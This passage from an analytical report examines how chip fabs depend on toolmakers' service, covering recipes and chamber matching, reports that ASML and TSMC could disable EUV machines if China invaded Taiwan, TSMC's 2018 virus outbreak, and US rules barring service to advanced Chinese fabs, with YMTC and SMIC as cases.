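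Some shared components are separate from the tool, which makes it easier for outside companies to service them. Many of the pumps are in the sub-fab, a level below the cleanroom, according to two Edwards engineers in Semiconductor Digest (2016). A pump company can maintain them there without opening the chamber. In *Revolutionizing China's semiconductor supply chain*, Yole Group expects Chinese competition to spread to pumps and wafer-handling robots, but considers VAT, Horiba and Inficon still very solid in China for the medium term. Components close to the wafer are harder to replace because small differences in them affect the chips.

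A toolmaker gets the most control from parts specific to its own tools, such as the chamber body, circuit boards, and the electrostatic chuck, which holds the wafer in place with electric charge and helps control its temperature. A repair shop may be able to resurface a chuck, but a fab that needs a new one for a recent model may have no supplier other than the toolmaker. The control software, including its service functions, is just as specific to the toolmaker.

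Supporting installed tools is also a large business for makers of deposition and etching tools. Lam Research (2026) reported $2.47 billion of customer-support revenue for the quarter that ended in June, 37% of its total. Service and upgrades made up 30% of ASML's total in the same quarter. Lam's figure also includes sales of older types of tool, so its higher share doesn't show that its customers are more dependent on vendor support.

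### Recipes and chamber matching

A recipe is the list of settings a chamber follows for one step, such as pressure, power, gas flows and wafer temperature. To find a good one, engineers typically test about a hundred combinations out of potentially many trillions, at more than $1,000 per test, according to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023).

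Kanarik and colleagues, who all worked at Lam, used a game to measure the value of experience. Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep hole in a simulated wafer, where a random recipe had a 0.003% chance of working. The best engineer reached the target at a notional cost of $105,000. Engineers with more than seven years' experience made the same progress as those with less than one year at about half the cost, although each group had only three people.

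Even 300 recipes at $105,000 each would come to about $32 million, which is small for a fab that costs billions of dollars. Time and skilled people are probably scarcer than money, especially since a change to one step can disrupt later steps.

A fab keeps its working recipes when a toolmaker's engineers leave, so it would miss their knowledge most when developing a new process. Software may replace some of that knowledge. In the game, algorithms working alone beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts, but when that engineer made the early choices and the best algorithm finished the job, the median cost fell to $52,000. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that algorithms could be most useful for processes that need only retuning, which is the work a cut-off fab would have to do on its existing recipes. Their algorithms started with no knowledge of etching, so the game probably understates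 what AI could do for a fab in 2026. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) describes one later attempt to generate etching recipes with AI.

The same recipe can give different results in two chambers of the same model, because their parts differ slightly and have aged differently. Chamber matching means making the results agree. A fab with matched chambers can send a wafer to whichever is free. *Chamber matching in semiconductor manufacturing using statistical analysis and run-to-run control* (2016), an MIT thesis, lists this flexibility among the expected benefits for the chipmaker Analog Devices.

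Hwang and Tonnis (2014), of Lam's etch group, described a method that measures how much each hardware subsystem varies and how sensitive the process is to that variation. In its simplest form, the idea is:

ΔE ≈ s₁·Δh₁ + s₂·Δh₂ + …

ΔE is the difference in the result, such as line width. Each Δh is a difference between the chambers, such as wafer temperature, and each s is the change in the result per unit of that difference. Suppose lines widen by 0.5 nm per degree and by 0.2 nm for each extra 1% of gas. A chamber that runs 2 degrees hotter with 3% more gas will print lines 1.6 nm too wide. Engineers could correct the width by changing the pressure, but that might spoil the depth, so finding the faulty part is usually better. A toolmaker has an advantage here because it can learn each part's normal range from many customers' chambers.

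Chipmakers can do some of this themselves. In *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues at Samsung compare the sensor readings of many chambers. One of their methods treats the largest cluster of readings as normal and scores a chamber worse the further its readings lie from that cluster. The method needs no perfect reference chamber and can cover tools from different makers. Its scores closely tracked the variance of the sensor data, so it finds unusual chambers, but this is only indirect evidence that those chambers make worse chips.

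### How the dependence compares with lithography

A fab that loses a toolmaker has more alternatives in deposition and etching than in lithography. It can buy most new tools from any of several suppliers, get many parts from third parties, and often shift work to another chamber. Spare chambers help little, though, when every chamber needs the same unavailable part.

Chinese competitors are also gaining market share in deposition and etching, while lithography remains one of their weakest areas, according to Tavenner (2026) in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*. But Li (2026) reports in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that slow deliveries of components could delay their record orders.

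A fab can even use a working foreign tool to help replace it, though no Chinese fab can do this with EUV. According to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), Chinese fabs often install a domestic tool next to a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign tool's results to calibrate the domestic one.

Some specialised tools are nearly as hard to replace as scanners. Cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures, are one example. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only Lam and Tokyo Electron could make the ones for advanced NAND memory, and they saw no viable Chinese competitor.

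The dependence is also broader than in lithography, since nearly half of the hundreds of steps in making a chip use plasma processes such as deposition and etching. Small losses add up over so many steps. If 300 steps each spoiled an extra 0.1% of the chips, the fab would lose 26% of its output. Advanced Chinese fabs kept running after American engineers left in 2022, but McGuire credits continued help from companies in allied countries, so this doesn't show that the fabs could manage alone.

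### Inspection tools

Inspection and measurement tools have no plasma to erode them, but they need accurate calibration, and fabs have fewer suppliers to choose from. KLA is especially strong. Patel and colleagues quote its chief executive, Rick Wallace, telling investors in 2023 that its market share in China "continues to be strong". McGuire puts the five big toolmakers' share of the inspection and measurement market at 100%, which is too high because smaller companies such as Onto Innovation also sell measuring tools.

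A fab relies on measuring tools whenever it requalifies a deposition or etching chamber after a wet clean. If a tool's measurements drift, the fab may return a bad chamber to production or reject a good one. Measuring tools also have to agree with one another. An Onto engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Tool Matching Getting Tougher Across Test & Metrology* considers tool matching essential at every critical step. Losing KLA's support for its measuring tools could make it harder to maintain other companies' tools.

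## The reports that EUV machines in Taiwan could be disabled

Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, most of them in the fabs of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has bought more EUV machines than any other chipmaker. If China invaded Taiwan, it could seize those machines, which the Netherlands and the United States have tried for years to stop it from getting. On 21 May 2024, the day after Taiwan inaugurated a president whom Beijing had called an "instigator of war", Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines.

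### What Bloomberg's sources claimed

Bloomberg Law published the story as *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), and TechCentral, a South African news site, republished the full text. The story relies on at least four anonymous sources. Bloomberg does not give their employers or nationalities, or say whether any of them had worked on the machines. It gives the number of sources for some claims but not others.

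| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the machines if China invades | "People familiar with the matter", number not given |
| US officials privately raised the risk of an attack with Dutch and Taiwanese officials | Two of these people |
| ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely | Two others |
| The Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion to assess the risks | The same two others |
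| ASML can force a shutdown remotely as part of servicing and updates | "The people", number not given |
| EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts | "The people", number not given |

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US departments of defence and commerce did not respond.

Two sources reported ASML's reassurance to officials, but their account covers only what the company said. ASML knows its machines better than anyone, so its assurance deserves considerable weight. But it also had a reason to sound confident, because governments worried about losing EUV machines in a war might otherwise restrict sales to Taiwan. Bloomberg does not mention a demonstration or describe the Dutch simulations or their results. The simulations may have dealt with chip shortages and diplomacy, and nothing suggests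 that anyone tried to shut down a real machine.

TSMC's role is even less clear. Bloomberg credits both companies with ways to disable the machines but explains only how ASML might do it. The closest it comes to explaining TSMC's method is a passage on joint service contracts, under which certain customers do some routine maintenance themselves and have access to their own machines' systems. Engineers with that access could presumably stop a machine, as the operators of most factory equipment can.

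Bloomberg also reports that ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data. This is not a denial that ASML could disable the machines, because a company could be able to stop a machine without being able to read the customer's chip designs or process settings.

Bloomberg describes the remote shutdown in only one sentence, saying that EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and that "as part of that" ASML can force a shutoff that would act as a kill switch. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) and *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) both interpret this as a software update during maintenance. If they are right, ASML would have to wait for an update, and a suspicious operator could refuse to install it. A direct command over a live connection would avoid that weakness, but Gerhardt's presentation on ASML's remote support does not make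 clear whether the company can send one.

*ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* noted that it wasn't clear how ASML could disable equipment inside a Taiwanese factory. TNW also called the capability uncertain, and ASML declined to comment to it. TNW speculated that a kill switch could easily be hidden in the machines' millions of lines of code, but the amount of code isn't evidence that one exists.

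Some versions of the story also went further than Bloomberg's original. The Bangkok Post ran an edited copy that began "Plans are in place to disable" the machines. Bloomberg had reported that the machines could be disabled, but it did not report a plan to do so, an event that would trigger one, or a person with the authority to give the order.

### Responses to the report

Two days later, Taiwan's new science and technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, answered a lawmaker's question about the story. "According to today's smart chip manufacturing technology, it can be done," he said, adding that any machinery can be stopped remotely "if it is linked online" (Bloomberg, *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off*, 2024).

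Wu's answer supports the idea that a remote stop is technically possible. But he was making a general point about connected machines in any industry, and he did not say that ASML had such a system or that he had seen one. He also said "we" could control the machinery, which could mean the government, TSMC or the suppliers. His point applies only while the machines are connected, and an invasion could easily disconnect a fab.

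Reacting to the reports, Luo Guozhao, founder of a technology company, told the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that disabling a lithography machine remotely would not be difficult (Ni and Li, 2024). He said that many machines have network connections for upgrades and fault diagnosis, and that in extreme circumstances a supplier could use these connections to do damage. He claimed that people in the industry know this but avoid saying so because it would hurt their companies' image. Ni and Li do not mention any experience he had with EUV machines, so his remarks show only that the claim seemed plausible to an outsider.

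Luo's point about image helps to explain ASML's silence. If the company confirmed that it could stop a customer's machines, every customer would wonder when it might do so, and a denial would contradict the reassurance it had reportedly given the Dutch government. ASML would therefore have reason not to comment whether the story was true or false.

The Dutch government's silence is similarly hard to interpret. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), the trade minister answered parliamentary questions about a separate dispute over ASML and wrote that the cabinet does not publicly discuss the content or nature of its contacts with individual companies or other countries. Under that policy, the government would not confirm or deny a private meeting about Taiwan.

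### What Liu and Chen said in 2022

Before Bloomberg's story, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had said publicly that an invader could not use the company's fabs. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he told CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022), because an invasion would make its factory "non-operable". Bloomberg later cited this as a hint that the machines would be out of order. It dated the interview to September, but CNN had broadcast it on 31 July.

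Liu said the factory depends on real-time contact with Europe, Japan and the United States, and listed materials, chemicals, spare parts and "engineering software diagnosis". (CNN's rush transcript has "real time correction", but *TSMC chairman*, by van Gerven, has the more likely "real-time connection".) A fab could lose everything on that list without anyone sending a command to a machine, so Liu's reasons had little to do with a kill switch.

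Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, made a similar argument to lawmakers on 12 October 2022. Five days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that American officials were planning for a possible attack on Taiwan and had considered evacuating TSMC's engineers. Some former US officials wanted the US government to go further and make clear that it would destroy the fabs if China occupied the island.

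Chen thought this unnecessary. According to Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*, he said China might capture the "golden hen" but would get no golden eggs, because TSMC could not continue production without foreign components and equipment such as ASML's. He argued that the United States and other countries could therefore stop TSMC's output without destroying its buildings.

Both men had an interest in this conclusion. Liu wanted his company to seem not worth seizing, and Chen was arguing against the destruction of his country's most valuable industry. Their account still fits what is known about how EUV machines wear and how much support they need. Neither said how long the fabs would keep running, which would matter a great deal to an occupier. "Non-operable" could describe a fab that stops within days or one that gradually fails over a year.

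### Four things "disable" could mean

Bloomberg's sources and the two Taiwanese leaders were describing different ways the machines could stop working. ASML could stop a machine remotely, refuse to support its software, or stop providing parts and engineers. TSMC's own staff could also disable the machines on site. The entries below on speed and reversibility are mostly inferences, because no public source gives tested figures.

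| Meaning | Who must act | If the fab's outside connection is cut | Speed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote stop | ASML | Probably fails | Probably minutes to hours | Probably, with ASML's help |
| Refusal of software support | ASML | Still works | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Withdrawal of parts and engineers | ASML and its suppliers | Still works | Days to months, depending on the fault | Mostly |
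| Action on site | TSMC's staff | Still works | Probably minutes to hours | Depends on what they do |

#### A remote stop

The evidence that ASML can stop EUV machines remotely is the anonymous accounts, Wu's general remark and a connection that can carry commands. Together these make it likely that ASML can stop at least some of the machines under normal conditions, but they are much weaker evidence that it could do so in a war, against the wishes of whoever controlled the fab.

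An occupier could unplug ASML's connection to the fab. China might also cut it accidentally or as part of the attack, since most of Taiwan's international internet traffic travels through undersea cables. A machine could in principle shut itself down after losing contact with ASML, but none of Bloomberg's sources describes such a feature. It would risk halting ordinary customers' production whenever a network failed.

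ASML would therefore probably have to act before an invader reached the fabs, and perhaps before the first cables failed, while TSMC was still running them. Someone would have to decide, with incomplete information, to halt a friendly customer's most valuable machines. If the attack then failed or never came, ASML would have done the damage itself, but waiting for certainty might leave it without a connection. Bloomberg does not say whether TSMC has agreed to a remote stop, or whether the Dutch government could order one.

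Bloomberg's sources described a shutoff and did not mention physical damage, so ASML could presumably restart a disabled machine. It is unknown whether anyone else could. An occupier would have the machines and possibly some of the engineers who had maintained them, but might lack the software or service access needed to restart them. After a long shutdown, a machine might also need recalibration before it could print usable chips.

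Even an EUV machine that never ran again would have some value to China. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML it suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied this, and no evidence has become public. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) concluded in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that physical access to such a machine could speed up China's work on components and reveal some design choices, but would not give it the experience of integrating the parts, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain the machine.

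The same reasoning applies to machines captured in Taiwan, though China would have many to take apart there and might find people who knew how to run them. Disabling the machines remotely would prevent immediate production but leave their components available for study, which hardly depends on whether a machine will start. Gilli and colleagues also cite reports from December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build an EUV prototype by studying parts of older machines.

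The reported shutoff also covers only EUV machines. Disabling them all would halt TSMC's leading processes, but its immersion DUV scanners could keep printing older designs for as long as they had materials, parts and power. An occupier might use those scanners to make 7 nm chips, as SMIC has done.

#### Refusal of software support

ASML could stop providing updates, remote diagnosis and new software licences. Liu's mention of software diagnosis is on-the-record evidence that TSMC depends on some of this help, but not that a machine would stop on the day the help ended. An occupier who disconnected the machines to prevent a remote shutdown would also lose remote diagnosis, even if ASML were willing to continue it.

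The loss would be small at first because TSMC's experienced staff could handle familiar problems. But the first serious fault they could not trace might idle a machine for a long time. ASML could restore support quickly, though machines already out of action would still need repair.

#### Withdrawal of parts and engineers

Liu and Chen both named parts or components among the things TSMC needs from abroad, and Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spares. The technical evidence on wear also supports the claim that output would fall. Withdrawal is therefore the best-supported of the four meanings, although "quickly" is vague.

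An imaginary fleet of EUV machines shows how widely the time could vary. Suppose each machine has two faults a week and local staff can fix 95% of them, the share that one ASML engineer in Arizona estimated for problems there. A machine would then meet an unfixable fault every ten weeks on average. If these faults occur at random and nobody ever repairs them, the share of machines still running after t weeks is:

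share running = e^(−t/10)

Half the fleet would be out of action after about seven weeks and 90% after 23. These figures depend heavily on the fault rate, which is invented. At one fault every two weeks, half the machines would still be running after about 28 weeks. The fab could also slow the decline by using parts from broken machines to repair others. But without ASML's local engineers, it would probably fix fewer than 95% of its faults.

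Fabs in Taiwan have some advantages over Chinese fabs in maintaining the machines. An invader might capture ASML's local stocks of spare parts, its collector-cleaning factory and its training centre. Some TSMC staff already know how to do routine maintenance because of joint service contracts. ASML could order its employees to leave, but those with homes and families in Taiwan might be unable or unwilling to go.

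A war would cause shortages even if no company or government decided to withdraw support. Ships and aircraft might stop arriving, and the chemicals and gases on Liu's list would run out along with the spare parts. These shortages would affect every part of the fab, including tools from other vendors than ASML. If trade resumed, deliveries could reverse much of the effect, but recovery would take longer if the machines had stood idle or been repaired badly.

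#### Action by TSMC's staff

The people who run the machines are best placed to stop them. They would need no connection to the Netherlands and could act quickly, as long as they were still in the fab and willing. An ordinary shutdown would be easy to reverse, but deliberate damage could be permanent, particularly if the machine needed parts that only ASML or Zeiss could provide.

There is little public evidence of a plan for this. Bloomberg's statement that TSMC can also disable the machines may refer to such a plan, but the story gives no details. Taiwanese officials rejected the related American ideas in 2022. Taiwan News reported that Chen denied reports of plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. Asked about the same report, defence minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said "There is no such plot" and that the military had not rehearsed one in war games, the South China Morning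 Post reported.

These denials are from 2022 and do not rule out private preparations by TSMC, or that employees might decide on their own to disable the machines. An official who wanted to keep such a plan secret would also deny it. Still, staff would face a hard choice, because disabling the machines would destroy their own livelihoods, and an occupier could punish them or force them to undo the damage.

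Evacuating the engineers would remove much of the knowledge needed to run the fab without damaging a machine. An occupier could bring in engineers from China, but they would have no production experience with EUV. Evacuation would take effect more slowly than sabotage, and the effect would reverse if the engineers came back.

ASML and TSMC could also combine these measures. If ASML stopped the machines remotely and then refused all help, the stop would last longer, because an occupier would have to restart the machines without the company that designed them. The remote stop would also prevent the weeks or months of production that might continue if ASML only withdrew its help.

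### The 2018 virus outbreak at TSMC

No one is known to have remotely stopped machines at TSMC, but a computer virus did disrupt tools and computer systems in its Taiwanese fabs, starting on the evening of 3 August 2018. TSMC (2018) blamed a mistake during the installation of software for a new tool. The virus spread when the tool was connected to the company's network.

TSMC later said in its annual report that the malicious software was already on the new equipment without the company's knowledge, and admitted that its firewalls had failed to contain it. ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry* (2018) identified the virus as a variant of WannaCry, a program that had spread around the world the year before and demanded payment to unlock files. The virus reached sites in Tainan, Hsinchu and Taichung. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company had installed tens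 of thousands of tools and this had never happened before.

By 2 p.m. on 5 August, less than two days after the outbreak began, TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected tools. Its accounts confirm that it had recovered all of them by 6 August. The company first expected the outage to reduce third-quarter revenue by about 3%, which ITPro put at $255 million, but this included sales that TSMC expected to make up in the following quarter. It later recorded a loss of NT$2.6 billion, or $85 million, which it had to absorb.

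The outage shows that a software fault can halt tools at several sites almost at once without physically damaging them. It isn't evidence of a kill switch in EUV machines, because the virus spread through computer systems generally and TSMC did not say which kinds of tool it affected.

TSMC's quick recovery in 2018 is only a partial guide to what would happen after a deliberate stop. TSMC had its full staff, working networks and suppliers with good reason to help, and the virus was of a known type that many security specialists had already studied. ASML normally helps with a recovery, but if it had stopped the machines itself, it would be trying to prevent one. An occupier might need far longer than three days to restart the machines, and might never succeed.

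For a false alarm, though, 2018 may be a better comparison. ASML and TSMC would both want the machines running again and might manage it in days. TSMC's losses would probably be much larger now, because the company has grown and depends more on its most advanced chips. By May 2024 it was making 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, according to a TSMC executive quoted by Bloomberg.

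In January 2019, TSMC discovered that a batch of substandard resist had contaminated wafers at one fab. It estimated the loss at NT$6.1 billion, more than twice the cost of the virus outbreak. The machines could keep running during such an incident and still produce wafers that TSMC had to throw away. This supports Liu's broader argument that a working fab needs much more than working scanners.

After the outbreak, TSMC introduced an automated system to prevent staff from installing unprotected tools. It also strengthened the network controls that stop a virus from spreading between tools and between fabs. These measures were meant to stop malware, but better control over what reaches a tool could also make it easier for a fab to block the toolmaker's remote access.

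## The US ban on servicing advanced Chinese fabs

In October 2022, American toolmakers stopped supporting some of China's most advanced fabs to comply with a new export control rule from the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Nobody has tested how Taiwan's EUV machines would fare without ASML, so what has happened at those Chinese fabs since is the best available evidence of what withdrawing service does, although the same rule also cut them off from many new tools.

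### How the rule covers a repair

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control "items", which include goods, software and technical information. American items are subject to the EAR, and so are some foreign items that have American content or were made with American technology. Repairs require both items and people, which the 2022 rule restricts in separate sections of the EAR.

Under Section 744.23, a company needs a licence to send any item subject to the EAR to a Chinese fab if it knows the fab makes chips beyond certain thresholds. This applies to replacement valves, software updates and repair instructions as well as new etching chambers. US export rules have an exception for replacement parts, but the bureau allowed no exceptions to this section.

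Section 744.6 restricts the activities of "US persons", mainly American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. Under the 2022 version, they needed a licence to ship foreign items to an advanced Chinese fab or to service foreign items there. An American engineer without a licence could therefore break the rule by repairing a Japanese tool there with Japanese parts.

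Section 744.6 has an unusual legal basis, because Congress had let the bureau control Americans' support for nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence, but had not mentioned chipmaking. The bureau argued that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons, and that China's merging of civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which chips do. The bureau therefore required a licence even when an engineer could not find out what the chips were for.

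A company can't avoid the rule by not asking what a Chinese fab makes. If it doesn't know whether the fab is advanced, it still needs a licence to supply chipmaking equipment and materials, as well as the related software and technology.

The bureau applies a "presumption of denial" to licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs, which means it will normally refuse them. It estimated that the chipmaking part of section 744.23 would bring in 25 more applications a year, and that the limit on Americans shipping foreign items would bring in five. Those numbers are small for an industry that constantly sends parts to its customers, so the bureau probably assumed that most companies would stop shipping rather than apply.

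### Which fabs count as advanced

The 2022 rule set a threshold for each of three kinds of chip:

| Kind of chip | A fab is advanced if it makes |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors, including AI chips) | Chips with non-planar transistors, or at 16/14 nm or below |
| DRAM (a computer's working memory) | Chips with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
| NAND (long-term storage) | Chips with 128 layers or more |

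Non-planar transistors rise above the wafer's surface instead of lying flat. Chipmakers adopted them at about the 16 nm generation. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next.

The thresholds apply to the fab rather than to individual tools, so if a fab makes chips beyond the threshold, the rule covers parts for even its oldest and simplest machines. A fab below the threshold can keep its American engineers, and CSIS confirmed in 2024 that supporting China's production of older chips was still legal.

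The ban's reach therefore depends on how a fab is defined. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge, with an automated track that can carry wafers between them. In 2024 the United States treated one as an advanced fab and the other as a producer of older chips, which could import many foreign tools. Patel and colleagues doubted that the two were really separate. If wafers cross the bridge, a toolmaker could legally service a machine in the older-chip building even though it helps make advanced chips for the other.

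The 2022 rule covered CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, but according to Patel and colleagues, a new way of calculating half-pitch in 2023 put the company's chips just outside the threshold. CXMT had not changed its manufacturing process, only renamed it "19 nm". By November 2025, CXMT was again among the companies that US persons could not freely support, according to McGuire.

### Changes since 2022

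The bureau revised the rules in October 2023 with *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Federal Register, 2023). The revision extended the list of tools that need a licence for China and exempted many individual Americans from section 744.6. Americans can now service foreign tools in advanced Chinese fabs if their employer is based in the United States or a listed friendly country, such as the Netherlands or Japan, and no Chinese company has a majority stake in it.

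The exemption is for individuals, so American companies still need a licence. The examples below follow section 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, as it stood in the eCFR, the government's online text, in August 2026. They all involve servicing a foreign tool that is not subject to the EAR, in an advanced Chinese-owned fab.

| Who services the tool | Licence needed under section 744.6? |
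|---|---|
| An American citizen employed by the fab | Yes |
| An American citizen employed by ASML or Tokyo Electron | No |
| A Chinese citizen employed by ASML in China | No |
| Lam Research, whichever engineer it sends | Yes |

An American freelancer could do a job for Tokyo Electron without a licence but would need one to do the same job for a Chinese repair firm. The 2023 change spared ASML and Tokyo Electron from checking every engineer's nationality and left the ban to fall mainly on American toolmakers and on Americans working for Chinese companies.

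American toolmakers could still get around the controls on items. Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that Lam could not send a certain etching chamber to China from its American factories, but could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese logic fab if no US persons took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. They said Applied Materials and KLA used factories in Singapore in the same way.

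The bureau acted against such sales in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A foreign direct product rule applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Until then, a foreign-made tool generally needed a licence only if more than 25% of its content was American. According to McGuire, the new rule covers any tool on the controlled list, and anything sent to a designated advanced fab, if it contains even one American component or one chip made with American equipment. Nearly every modern tool contains such a chip.

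However, the bureau exempted goods from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Under this rule, ASML can still send a Dutch spare part to an advanced Chinese fab without an American licence if Dutch law allows it. The MATCH Act, a 2026 US bill, is meant to close that gap.

Section 744.6 has changed little since. Its most recent amendment, as of August 2026, came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which mainly concerns the checks that chipmakers and packaging companies must make on their customers. Under the current text, the bureau considers a licence application case by case, instead of presuming denial, if an unrestricted product could do the same job as the restricted one. Better Chinese or Japanese alternatives could therefore make it easier for an American company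 to argue for a licence.

### The withdrawal of October 2022

The bureau announced the rule on 7 October 2022, and its limits on US persons took effect on 12 October. The clearest case of suppliers pulling out was at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading NAND maker. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun, or were about to begin, withdrawing staff from YMTC.

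The three companies had dozens of people there, according to Jeong, in *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support*. They stopped supporting installed tools and paused the installation of new ones. Other companies and fabs felt the effects too:

- ASML told its employees in the United States not to service customers in China, Jeong reported.
- KLA planned to stop sales and service to all advanced fabs in China from 12 October, according to Evertiq, including those of the South Korean company SK Hynix.
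- Lam removed American engineers from its Chinese operations, S&P Global reported.
- YMTC let a number of core employees with US citizenship resign, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022).

Some of these steps may have been temporary, because companies were still working out what the rule allowed. But McGuire says the ban led all American companies to halt maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs, both in person and online.

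Predictions at the time were pessimistic. TrendForce warned that YMTC might fail to catch up with its foreign rivals if the United States tightened its sanctions. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence halved his estimate of SMIC's growth for 2023, and SMIC's shares fell by 9.3% in three days. However, one of Bloomberg's sources expected YMTC to keep some production lines running on stockpiled components.

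### YMTC after the withdrawal

Lam's finance chief later said a Chinese NAND customer, perhaps the company's largest, was "pretty strong in '22" and "went away in '23". He did not name it, but YMTC fits the description. He also said Lam had hardly any business left with Chinese-owned NAND makers. The break was therefore long enough to be a real test.

YMTC's technology seemed to become less advanced at first. It had developed chips with 232 layers, but a chip it made with more Chinese equipment had 70 fewer, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools*, which cited a report by Bloomberg and the research firm TechInsights. The report attributed the drop to lower production yields. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) also reported more defects in the chips made with Chinese equipment.

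YMTC denied that the yield of any particular equipment had determined the number of layers. It had an obvious interest in denying this, but a company can also choose fewer layers to cut costs or suit a particular product. Even with fewer layers, the chip had about 160, well above the US threshold of 128.

Output then grew quickly. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *中 YMTC, 낸드 물량서 'SK하이닉스' 앞지르나…'청주 19조'로 맞선다*, cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint for the third quarter of 2026:

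| Company | Share of NAND shipped, by storage capacity | Share of NAND revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 24% | 28% |
| SK Hynix | 21% | 19% |
| YMTC | 16% | 13% |

YMTC's shipments had grown by about 50% in a year, the fastest rate among the six big NAND makers. It can now process about 200,000 wafers a month, and a Korean government-backed institute expects its capacity to reach 390,000 in 2028.

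These figures rule out a collapse, but they reveal little about how efficiently YMTC works. Suppose a fab processes 200,000 wafers a month and 90% of its chips are good. If poor maintenance cuts the yield to 80%, the fab can get the same number of good chips by processing 225,000 wafers. Its shipments would stay the same while its costs rose by an eighth. A company with strong state support could bear those costs for years.

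The revenue figures are also inconclusive. YMTC earned about 19% less per unit of storage than the market average, but SK Hynix, which kept American support, earned about 10% less. YMTC sells relatively few of the expensive drives used in AI servers, which could explain much of its lower revenue per unit.

### SMIC after the withdrawal

Although SMIC was already under American restrictions before 2022, it made the 7 nm chip in Huawei's Mate 60 phone of 2023. CSIS called the chip "a legitimate breakthrough" for China, though still behind the best chips elsewhere. Patel and colleagues put SMIC about five years behind TSMC, which had introduced its 7 nm process in 2018. They also reported rumours of poor yields, especially on large chips.

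Progress since then has been slower. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China still couldn't make chips more advanced than 7 nm at scale. He blamed American controls in general, including the loss of advanced etching and deposition tools and the lack of EUV. TrendForce (2025) relayed an earlier report that SMIC would finish developing a 5 nm process that year, with wafers costing up to 50% more than TSMC's and a third of TSMC's yield. Those figures come from unnamed industry sources, and the report mainly attributed the extra cost to the lack of EUV machines. SMIC's slow progress is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the servicing ban.

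In May 2025, SMIC itself reported trouble with maintenance. Its first-quarter sales grew only 1.8%, compared with its forecast of 6–8%, according to SMM, a Chinese metals-market news service. Sales were roughly $90–140 million below forecast. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, attributed the shortfall to an unexpected event during annual maintenance and to equipment that SMIC found needed improvement when checking it for production.

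"The incident had affected the process accuracy and yield of our products," he said, according to Gao and Yeo's *China's top chipmaker SMIC plunges after projecting lower sales*. SMIC expected sales to fall by 4–6% in the second quarter. It called the problems one-time events, according to *SMIC (Minutes)* (2025), Dolphin Research's summary of the company's call with investors.

The Tom's Hardware article *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* linked the incident to the American ban. According to the article, accidents were more likely because SMIC's own engineers now had to do work the toolmakers had not formally qualified them to do. This is plausible, since a bad repair followed by poor accuracy is what one would expect from a fab that had lost expert help.

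But SMIC did not blame the ban or say which tools or fabs were affected. It makes many older chips in fabs that American companies can still service, so the accident may have happened somewhere the ban did not apply. Fabs with full support also have costly accidents, such as TSMC's contaminated resist in 2019. Analysts quoted by Gao and Yeo also attributed the weak forecast partly to falling prices and soft demand.

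SMIC reported that its shipments rose by 15% in the first quarter and that its average price per wafer fell. This also contradicts Tom's Hardware, which thought that SMIC had shipped less while its prices held steady. The tools had evidently kept running, but some of the wafers they made were worth less.

In the same quarter's results, SMIC listed shortages of parts, software and "service supports" among the risks to its business. Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one shows only that SMIC considered a shortage possible.

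### Why the fabs kept running

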